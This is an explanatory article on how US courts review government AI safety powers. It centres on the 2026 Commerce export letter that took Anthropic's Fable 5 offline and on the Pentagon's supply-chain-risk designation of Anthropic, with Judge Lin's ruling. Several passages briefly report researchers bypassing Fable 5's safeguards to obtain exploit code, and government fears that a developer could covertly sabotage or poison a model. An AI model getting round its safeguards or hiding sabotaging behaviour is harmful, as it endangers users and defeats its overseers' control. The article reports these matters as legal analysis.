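# Judicial review of government AI safety powers and of automated government decisions

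## AI safety powers and how courts review them

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a government act was lawful. A judge who thinks an order unwise may still have to uphold it. Two developments have brought the subject into AI policy. Governments now use legal powers, called "AI safety powers" here, to restrict, investigate, penalise or stop AI systems and their developers on grounds of safety or security. Governments also use software to make decisions about people and companies, such as whether a welfare claimant owes money back. A decision made wholly or mainly by software is an automated decision. Anyone who loses out in either way may go to court, and the judge asks much the same questions in both settings.

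The United States had no general federal licensing law for AI models in early December 2026. American courts have therefore had few AI statutes to interpret, and most of the rules come from disputes about procurement, national security, drug approval and benefits. Any judgment about how well these rules fit a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) is partly guesswork.

### What the powers do to their target

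A government can refuse to buy from a company, which leaves the company free, at least formally, to sell to everyone else. US procurement law already allows this through the supply-chain-risk designation, which lets an agency exclude a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts on security grounds. The Pentagon used it early in 2026 against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

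A demand for information requires a company to make disclosures but does not restrict its sales. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both statutes also authorize fines, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts at up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission impose fines too. In the US, a federal equivalent has only been proposed. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation and count each day separately.

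A block order stops the release or continued operation of a model. As of December 2026, no US federal statute written for AI authorized such orders, though bills before Congress would. The states have mostly moved away from the idea. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

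The federal government still achieved the effect of a block order by using export law. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system: Fable 5, for general use with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a named company now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. This one required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called in effect "a global kill switch". Just Security's *Legal Considerations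 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters dealing with China, but never one this broad.

Voluntary testing is the only category in which the government formally compels nothing. It rests mainly on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce letter. Under its terms, set out in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials were to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance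 requirement, and section 5(c) denies everyone any enforceable right under the order. The White House finalised the testing framework in August, but CBS News reported in September that the framework had not been published (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The heads of six companies signed a further voluntary accord with the president on 29 September. Its commitments include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

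All this may not be entirely voluntary in practice. On 26 June another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Taking part also does not protect developers. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, both the US and the UK had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

### A decision, a claimant and a court

A reviewing court asks its questions in a fairly settled order: whether there is a decision to review, whether this claimant may sue, whether the claim is in the right court and on time, whether the law authorised the act, whether the procedure was fair, whether the agency gave sound reasons, and what remedy follows. A claimant who fails on an early question never reaches the later ones. The June letter is a good test case because one of Anthropic's customers sued over it and the suit ended before any judge ruled.

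Most challenges to the federal government are brought under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which allows review only of final agency actions (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and fixes someone's rights or duties or has other legal consequences. The Commerce letter looks final on any reading. Executive Order 14409 is not reviewable under the APA, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the act. A claimant would have to wait for an agency to act under the order. Even a finding that a model is "covered" would probably not be a final action if it had no legal consequences.

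Congress can also remove judicial review, but courts start from what the Supreme Court has called a "strong presumption" that it did not mean to. Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)* (2024) treats this presumption as central to the subject. Export control is one area where Congress explicitly overrode it. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions, with two exceptions, from the APA's chapter on judicial review and its rules on public consultation and hearings. Challengers can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the agency acted wholly outside its powers (*ultra vires*). The *ultra vires* argument rarely wins. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court confined it to cases where an agency has gone entirely beyond its delegated powers and violated a specific prohibition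 in a statute. The closest thing to a block order that any American AI company has yet received came under export-control law, which excludes most ordinary review.

Next comes standing, the right to bring the case. *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) gives the standard federal test, which has three parts:

- The claimant has suffered an injury, or soon will, and the injury is concrete and personal to the claimant.
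- The injury is fairly traceable to what the defendant did.
- A ruling in the claimant's favour would probably put it right.

The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, is an American company with staff in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that its complaint relied on a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. Losing access to the model is a concrete injury. Causation is harder to show, because Commerce had written to Anthropic, not Legion, and had restricted only foreign nationals. American users lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from the others. A court might well have treated the general shutdown as the predictable result of a 90-minute deadline. Redress was easy to show, since Anthropic had the models back online within a day of Commerce withdrawing the controls.

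The right court and the deadline depend on the statute. By default, challengers file in a federal district court within six years. For APA claims, that period runs from the claimant's own injury under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024). Congress often sets a much shorter deadline. The main statute on excluding risky suppliers from procurement requires challengers to file directly in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Legion filed in the Washington district court on 23 June, eleven days after the letter.

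### Authority, before and after Loper Bright

An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, so the meaning of the statute often settles the case. Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), American judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that rule, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's view may still persuade them, especially if the agency has held it for a long time, but it no longer binds them.

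*Loper Bright* did not change the deference that courts give to an agency's findings of fact and policy judgments. It also accepted that Congress may deliberately give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate", in which case the judge enforces only the outer limits of that discretion. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about the storage of nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A forecast that a model will help someone attack a power grid is surely such a prediction. An AI developer can thus expect a court to interpret the statute independently but give the agency considerable deference on whether the developer's model is dangerous.

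The dispute over the June letter is mostly about what the law's words mean. Commerce had to show that letting a foreigner use Fable 5 over the internet was an "export". Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hardly a release. Commerce explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not reveal it, and its rules leave out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011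 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

One argument for the government was that access to a model might leak the technology, because a rival can question the model at scale and train its own system on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Rozenshtein also thought it arguable that some outputs are themselves controlled technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks. That theory would support a control on certain outputs better than a ban on all foreign use. The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered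 every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown saw a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services but no precedent for such a broad restriction.

The challengers had the better argument if a court read the statute independently, but it is doubtful that a court would have done so. *Loper Bright* rests largely on section 706 of the APA, one of the sections that export law makes inapplicable, and an *ultra vires* claim requires a much plainer error than a mistaken reading. The word "release" also appears in Commerce's own regulations, and under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) courts may still defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous rules, though less readily when the agency has reversed itself. The "major questions" doctrine favors the challengers, because it leads judges to expect clear words from Congress before they find a power of vast economic or political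 weight in a statute. Lawyers for an AI company would certainly cite *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a statute on economic emergencies did not allow the president to impose tariffs. *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (2026), a casebook update, lists the case under the major questions doctrine.

### Fair procedure and reasons

The US Constitution forbids the state to take away liberty or property without due process, which in most cases means fair notice and a chance to respond. How much process, and whether it must come before the decision takes effect, depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Courts weigh three factors:

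- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce an error, together with the probable value of added safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay that more procedure would bring.

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after an exchange of paperwork and argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court disagreed because disability benefits did not depend on poverty, the medical evidence was mostly in documents, hearings for everyone would be expensive, and Eldridge could have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before the state cut off welfare, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on.

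No court applied these factors to the June letter, but the likely arguments are clear. Anthropic had a large interest at stake, its two newest products. The risk of error depended on a technical dispute about the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that had prompted the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass enabled a "cyber weapon"; Anthropic maintained that it exposed a handful of minor flaws that other public models could also find. A few days to reply would help most in disputes like this. The government would have answered that a few days is too long if the weapon is real, and courts have been receptive to such arguments since at least 1908, when the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled poultry from a cold store before any hearing. According to Sacks, officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it had refused. If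 so, the company had some warning, though not of a worldwide licence requirement.

Besides fair notice, the APA requires agencies to give reasons. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a reasoned explanation that the evidence supports. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against a regulator that had dropped a rule on airbags and automatic seatbelts without properly considering whether to require airbags alone. A reviewing court normally relies on the administrative record, which consists of the documents the agency had before it when it decided. This excludes later evidence and explanations that government lawyers first offer in court.

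### What a winner gets

While a case is pending, a claimant can ask for a stay, which temporarily suspends the decision. An injunction is a court order that requires a party to do or stop doing something, either during the case or permanently. When deciding whether to grant either, the judge weighs harm to the claimant against harm to others and the public interest, and early in a case also considers who is likely to win. A government that pleads national security starts with an advantage.

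When an APA challenge succeeds, the court usually cancels the decision, a remedy called vacatur. Hite (2025), in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, notes that courts regard this as the "ordinary" remedy. The alternative is remand without vacatur, in which the court sends the decision back for correction but leaves it in force meanwhile. Judges in Washington choose between the two by considering how serious the defect is and how much disruption cancellation would cause. A developer could therefore prove that a block order was badly reasoned and still have its model kept offline if the judge took the danger seriously.

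Lawyers also disagree about whom a ruling protects. Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) recounts a 2022 Supreme Court argument in which the government said a court may set a regulation aside only for the parties before it. Chief Justice Roberts called this position "fairly radical". In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Court restricted injunctions that protect people who never sued, but lower courts have continued to cancel rules for everyone, according to Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief*. The disagreement matters much more for a rule that governs thousands of benefit claims than for a block order, because a block order is a single letter and cancelling it benefits every customer.

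The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to vacate the controls and gave notice that it would seek an injunction. Legion got neither, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after the suit began. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms that Legion dropped the case once access was restored. The court did not decide whether access is an export.

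### Review and merits appeal

Judicial review concerns whether a decision was lawful. In a merits appeal, a new decision-maker looks at the facts again, often with fresh evidence, and can replace the decision with a better one. Eldridge had the option of such an appeal, through a later hearing before an official who could restore the benefits. A court conducting judicial review does not remake the decision. If it finds an agency's reasons inadequate, it will generally send the matter back, and the agency may reach the same result with better reasons.

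With a few facts changed, the June dispute shows how a court could uphold an order that later evidence undermines. Commerce acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the same exploit task to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried could do the task, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose that Commerce had had clear statutory authority and that ordinary APA review applied. Suppose also that Commerce had given Anthropic a week to respond, considered the response and written a careful explanation based on the Amazon report, and that the comparison with other models arrived only afterwards. A court would uphold the order because it was authorised, the procedure was fair and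 the reasons were adequate on the record at the time. The model would stay offline even though it added nothing to what attackers could already do. An appeal body with power over the merits could consider the comparison and lift the order the same day.

Fable 5 came back after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, government testers examined the filter, and Commerce withdrew its controls 18 days after imposing them. Neither kind of proceeding led to its return.

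## The California ruling against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

When the Commerce letter arrived in June 2026, Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over an earlier exclusion. Judges did rule in that dispute, which began with two restrictions in a contract.

### Two limits on use

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its military customers used separate models, called Claude Gov, on looser terms than the public gets. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance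 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce either limit or see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about them by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides also made their case in public. Amodei published a long essay and gave a newspaper interview, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department (the administration calls it the Department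 of War), issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts.

The two sides met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

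President Trump replied on Truth Social the next afternoon. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that Anthropic had delivered "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and declared that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

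According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, both dated the day before and each invoking a different statute. One relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. The other relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security in federal procurement. Mayer Brown (2026) explained that challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Section 3252 has no such rule, so challenges under it start in a district court. Anthropic filed suit in both courts on 9 March. It lost the Washington case in September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

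Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in the California case on 26 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from carrying out either post or the § 3252 designation while the case continued. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it left the department free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. By then the government had conceded limits that made the designation much narrower than Hegseth's February post suggested. Its lawyers told the court that defence contractors could go on using Claude in their commercial work and in work for other agencies. They said the designation did not even stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military system.

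Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, and Anthropic won on nearly every claim. She decided the case by summary judgment, which a court may grant without a trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that could affect the outcome.

### A post on X as an agency decision

The government first argued that the court could not review Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings under the APA because the ban was not a final agency action. To support this, its lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to issue so broad an order and argued that the court should therefore assume he had not meant it.

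Lin applied the two-part test from *Bennett v. Spear*. The post completed a decision, because the head of the department had written it, addressed it to everyone concerned, made it effective immediately and ended it with the words "This decision is final." It also had legal consequences. From the moment the post appeared, a company that kept dealing with both Anthropic and the military was violating the order, and the Pentagon could quietly punish it by denying it another contract. Several law firms had warned their clients to reconsider their ties with Anthropic. In March a government lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against this part of the post, and Hegseth had never withdrawn it.

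Lin also found that the post could be a final action despite its informality, citing a 2003 case in which the Washington appeals court reviewed a rule that the Environmental Protection Agency had announced in a press release. She reasoned that if an order were not final whenever its author lacked the power to make it, as the government's argument implied, courts could never review the agencies that stray furthest from the law. Once the post counted as a final action, the government's concession about authority decided the claim.

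The other half of the post, in which Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic, was harder to decide. Anthropic argued that he had already made the decision and the staff only had to write it up. The government answered that legal consequences came only with the formal designation on 3 March. Lin left the question open because the designation was unlawful either way.

### Retaliation for speech

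The First Amendment protects companies as well as people from official punishment for what they say. Anthropic had to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest that its response would have this deterrent effect.

On the first point, the government argued that the case involved only a disagreement over contract terms, not speech. Lin relied on *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a union's bargaining with a state as speech on matters of great public concern. Amodei had been arguing about how governments should use frontier AI, a wider subject than one contract.

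The judge looked for motive in the timing and the officials' words. The punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo that Michael had written to justify it. He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic used the talks for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

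The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without any trouble, and that the sanctions came only when it refused the contract terms. They added that the department would hardly have kept negotiating after the public statements if speech were the problem. Lin was not persuaded. The two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised the product, and nobody in the department had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. She thought the continuing talks were separate from the sanctions and showed that officials were willing to make a deal in private after punishing the company in public.

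An appeals court could most easily disagree with Lin about whether Anthropic's public criticism made a difference to the designation. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February tied the designation to the contract terms, so Anthropic could apparently have avoided it by signing. Lin answered that the government had since said it was worried, whatever the contract provided, that Anthropic might secretly alter a model to suit its own moral views. She took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the designation. But lawyers wrote that description months later, and it is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done on 27 February. Michael's memo also lists Anthropic's insistence on its terms before it mentions the press. However, both the memo and the posts give public criticism as a reason for the designation, so it is hard for the government to prove that the criticism made no difference.

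The government's fallback argument relied on the greater room courts allow it to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it governs the public at large. In such cases, following *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), courts weigh the government's practical interests against the speaker's rights. The Supreme Court extended this balancing to contractors in 1996. Lin held that the balancing did not apply because the government went beyond dropping a supplier, as a customer might, and used its power to order thousands of other companies to stop dealing with that supplier.

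She added that Anthropic would also win under the balancing test, because the sanctions went far beyond the danger they were meant to address. The president's order covered agencies with no national security role. The government's conduct was also inconsistent with its stated fear. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national defence. Afterwards, officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model with strong cyber capabilities, and the National Security Agency began using it, according to news reports.

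Lin distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision that had upheld an executive order affecting federal unions despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. That order itself contained no hostile language and had a legitimate security basis, whereas the orders against Anthropic contained the hostility themselves. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

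### Reputation and the right to notice

Damage to reputation alone does not count as a loss of liberty or property, so it does not trigger due process. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a claimant can invoke due process by showing that the government damaged its reputation and, in doing so, also took away a legal right. In the classic case, *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief posted notices in liquor stores naming a woman as an excessive drinker. The notices shamed her and made it illegal to sell her alcohol.

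The designation clearly stigmatized Anthropic by marking it as a potential "adversary" of the United States. The government replied that the company had suffered no real stigma, and cited news reports of its growing revenue between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended the sanctions by then. The "plus" was the right to compete for government work on the same footing as everyone else, which the orders had removed. A company has this right even though it has no right to win a federal contract. The government objected that some agencies had been slow to comply, but Lin considered the scope of the orders rather than the speed of compliance.

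The remaining issue was the timing of the notice. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* and later cases, the government must normally give notice and a chance to respond before it makes a decision, unless there is an emergency. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms but not that the Pentagon suspected it of planning sabotage, and it learned the grounds for that suspicion only after it had sued.

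A warning might have changed the outcome, because Michael's main worry rested on a factual mistake. He had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public-sector work explained in sworn declarations why this was impossible:

- A deployed model is static. It does not change or degrade by itself, and Anthropic cannot reach it to alter it or shut it down.
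- Anthropic cannot send a model an update of the kind that ordinary software receives. It has to train a new model, which then replaces the old one completely.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new model before the Pentagon approves it for use, partly with prompts that imitate real tasks.
- Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov does record a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot interfere with the model.

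The government offered no evidence to the contrary. By the summer its lawyers said that live access to a deployed model had never been the department's "true concern". They argued instead that a future version might have hidden flaws that nobody could find because AI models are so opaque. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it had time to ask Anthropic about it first.

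The government also argued that Anthropic was sufficiently protected because, after the designation, it could ask the department to reconsider within 30 days or go to court. Lin accepted that later review can be enough in a real emergency, for example when a suspected terrorist group would move its money if warned. But the government had shown no urgency, and a six-month phase-out suggests there was little. Finally, the government argued that § 3252 lets the Pentagon withhold information about a designation. Lin noted that the government had filed its whole record on the public docket, so secrecy had not prevented it from telling Anthropic in advance. She also accepted that many designations under § 3252 can lawfully go ahead without prior notice, because the usual targets are foreign companies with no due process rights. Anthropic's position was different because it is a domestic company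 with a large federal business.

### The statute's definition

Congress passed what became § 3252 in 2010, when it worried that a global supply chain exposed military networks to attack. The section narrowly defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary could sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on it or degrade it. The remedy is also narrow, allowing the secretary to exclude the supplier from those systems and from components bought for them. The section does not let the secretary bar a company from other agencies, or forbid contractors to deal with it in unrelated business.

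Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic's restrictive terms met the definition because they gave the company an "operational veto." Lin read the statute as covering covert acts. Under that reading, a supplier that states its conditions openly, and loses the contract if the customer refuses them, is not engaged in subversion.

In court the government recast its argument as a prediction that Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, because the company had been hostile in public and one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The government's lawyers added that judges owe the most deference to predictions within an agency's expertise, which is the principle of *Baltimore Gas*. Lin was willing to assume "maximum deference" but still found no basis for the prediction. The executive had only asked a question, and Amodei had confirmed before the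 designation that the company had no objection to that use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only the department's distrust of a supplier it found difficult. Lin reasoned that if such distrust were enough, the secretary could use § 3252 against any vendor who bargained hard, and the definition would not limit that power.

The ruling is a useful but limited precedent for AI developers. The Pentagon had made no expert finding that Claude in particular was dangerous, so Lin did not second-guess one. A court would defer much more to a department that had test results or intelligence about a particular developer.

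### Missing steps and shifting reasons

Section 3252 dispenses with the hearings that a contractor normally gets before the government bars it from federal work. It instead imposes checks inside the government. The secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The secretary must also send committees of Congress a notice that discusses which milder measures the department considered and why it rejected them.

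Hegseth signed a statement that milder measures were not available. No one recorded what those measures were, and he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. The government argued in court that this would not prevent Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. Michael had not raised that point in his memo, and Lin observed that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

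The second defect was that Michael wrote the risk assessment, which Pentagon regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. He explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but the department had not amended the regulation. The government argued that the defects were harmless error because Hegseth was committed to his course and would have reached the same result. Lin refused to presume that better information would have made no difference to Hegseth or Congress.

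She went on to find the designation arbitrary and capricious, largely because the official reasons looked like a pretext that hid the real ones. The leading authority is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the evidence of how officials had reached the decision. Judges rarely find pretext. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022) for the rule that an official may prefer an outcome before the analysis begins, but the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider its policy. Here, Hegseth announced his decision on a Friday, Michael's memo was dated the following Monday, and the designation came on the Tuesday.

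The government's explanation also changed during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he no longer mentioned a shut-off and wrote only about the risk in new versions. The most awkward document for the government was an email Michael sent Amodei on the morning of 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. He included revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

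### Evidence from outside the record

Neither that email nor Anthropic's declarations about how its models work were in the administrative record, so Lin had to explain why she could consider them.

Lin could easily consider evidence from outside the agency's record on the constitutional claims. Courts in the Ninth Circuit usually allow it for such claims, since an agency is unlikely to put proof of its own retaliation in the file. For the APA claims, she used two exceptions. The first lets a judge consult outside material as background, to understand a technical subject and check the integrity of the agency's analysis, but not to decide whether the agency made a wise choice. Lin admitted the declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector work on that basis, because the Pentagon's record contained nothing about how Claude runs on its systems. The second lets a claimant who has already shown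 signs of bad faith from the record itself submit more evidence, and Lin admitted the email under it as further proof of pretext.

The government had weakened its own objection by relying on the same Anthropic declaration to describe the Pentagon's testing, and by adding Michael's two declarations to the record although he had written both after the decision. It also complained that Anthropic should have sent its technical evidence to the department first. Lin replied that Anthropic could not have rebutted accusations it had not seen. She added that her APA ruling did not depend on either document, which gives an appeals court fewer grounds for reversing it.

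The technical findings need some caution because Lin accepted Anthropic's account only because nobody contradicted it, and she did not hear experts or test the claims herself. It is hard to know whether prompting a model before deployment would expose a flaw that its developer had deliberately hidden. The government had strong reason to press this question but produced no evidence on it. The ruling therefore does not settle whether a developer could poison a model without the customer noticing.

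### The claims that failed

Anthropic lost its argument that the president had violated the separation of powers by ordering a government-wide ban. It had cited four procurement statutes in passing, but under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a claim that the president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Anthropic also had not shown that he clearly lacked any constitutional power of his own to give such an order.

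The APA did not cover the president's post, for the reason given in *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, so Anthropic challenged the agencies that obeyed it. It relied on 5 U.S.C. § 558(b), which forbids an agency to issue an order or impose a sanction without legal authority. The agencies called their actions "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected that description for nine agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, because each had cut its ties with Anthropic outright. She ruled against Anthropic on this claim for five others: Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA. They had begun to comply, by steps such as suspending access, but the record did not show a completed decision. This made little practical difference, because Anthropic still won its constitutional claims against all five. It lost every claim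 only against a few bodies that had taken no part, such as the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board.

### Vacatur, an injunction and the pending appeal

The government asked Lin for remand without vacatur, which would have sent the designation back to the Pentagon but left it in force. She found that the errors were too serious for this and that vacatur was unlikely to cause much disruption. Lin distinguished three cases in which the Washington appeals court had left designations in force on remand, including its August decision about the Chinese company Hesai. The court had found only procedural mistakes in those cases, which a better procedure might cure. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon had also misapplied the statute, and better procedure could not give Hegseth the power to order a boycott. Her preliminary injunction had already blocked the sanctions for five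 months, and the government could not identify any resulting harm.

The government then argued that Anthropic could not have both vacatur and an injunction. The Supreme Court suggested in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) that an injunction is unnecessary where vacatur already repairs the injury. Vacatur would not have repaired Anthropic's injury, because it cancels agency decisions and could not affect the president's directive. Without an injunction, other agencies could have started to enforce that directive again. Anthropic also had to show harm that money could not repair. Lin found such harm in the violation of the company's constitutional rights and in its likely losses. Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers if the sanctions returned, and more than a hundred business customers had already contacted it in alarm. The government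 pointed out that Anthropic was still speaking freely and had risen in value, but Lin again attributed both to the preliminary injunction.

Lin granted the relief in a separate order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the order vacated the designation and remanded the matter to the Pentagon, vacated the boycott and the other agencies' orders, and barred the government from giving effect to any of them. Lin refused to pause the order for even seven days. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

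The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Later that month the court paused the appeal at the government's request. MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026) quotes the government's argument that the Washington case might narrow the issues or "obviate the need" for review in California. The government must file a motion within 21 days after the Washington case is resolved. That case was still open in November because Anthropic had asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear it, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The paused appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction, which a final judgment normally replaces, so it may never produce a ruling on Lin's reasoning. For now, her judgment has removed one designation, but the other, under §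 4713, still stands.

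## The Washington appeals court's rulings on Hesai and Anthropic

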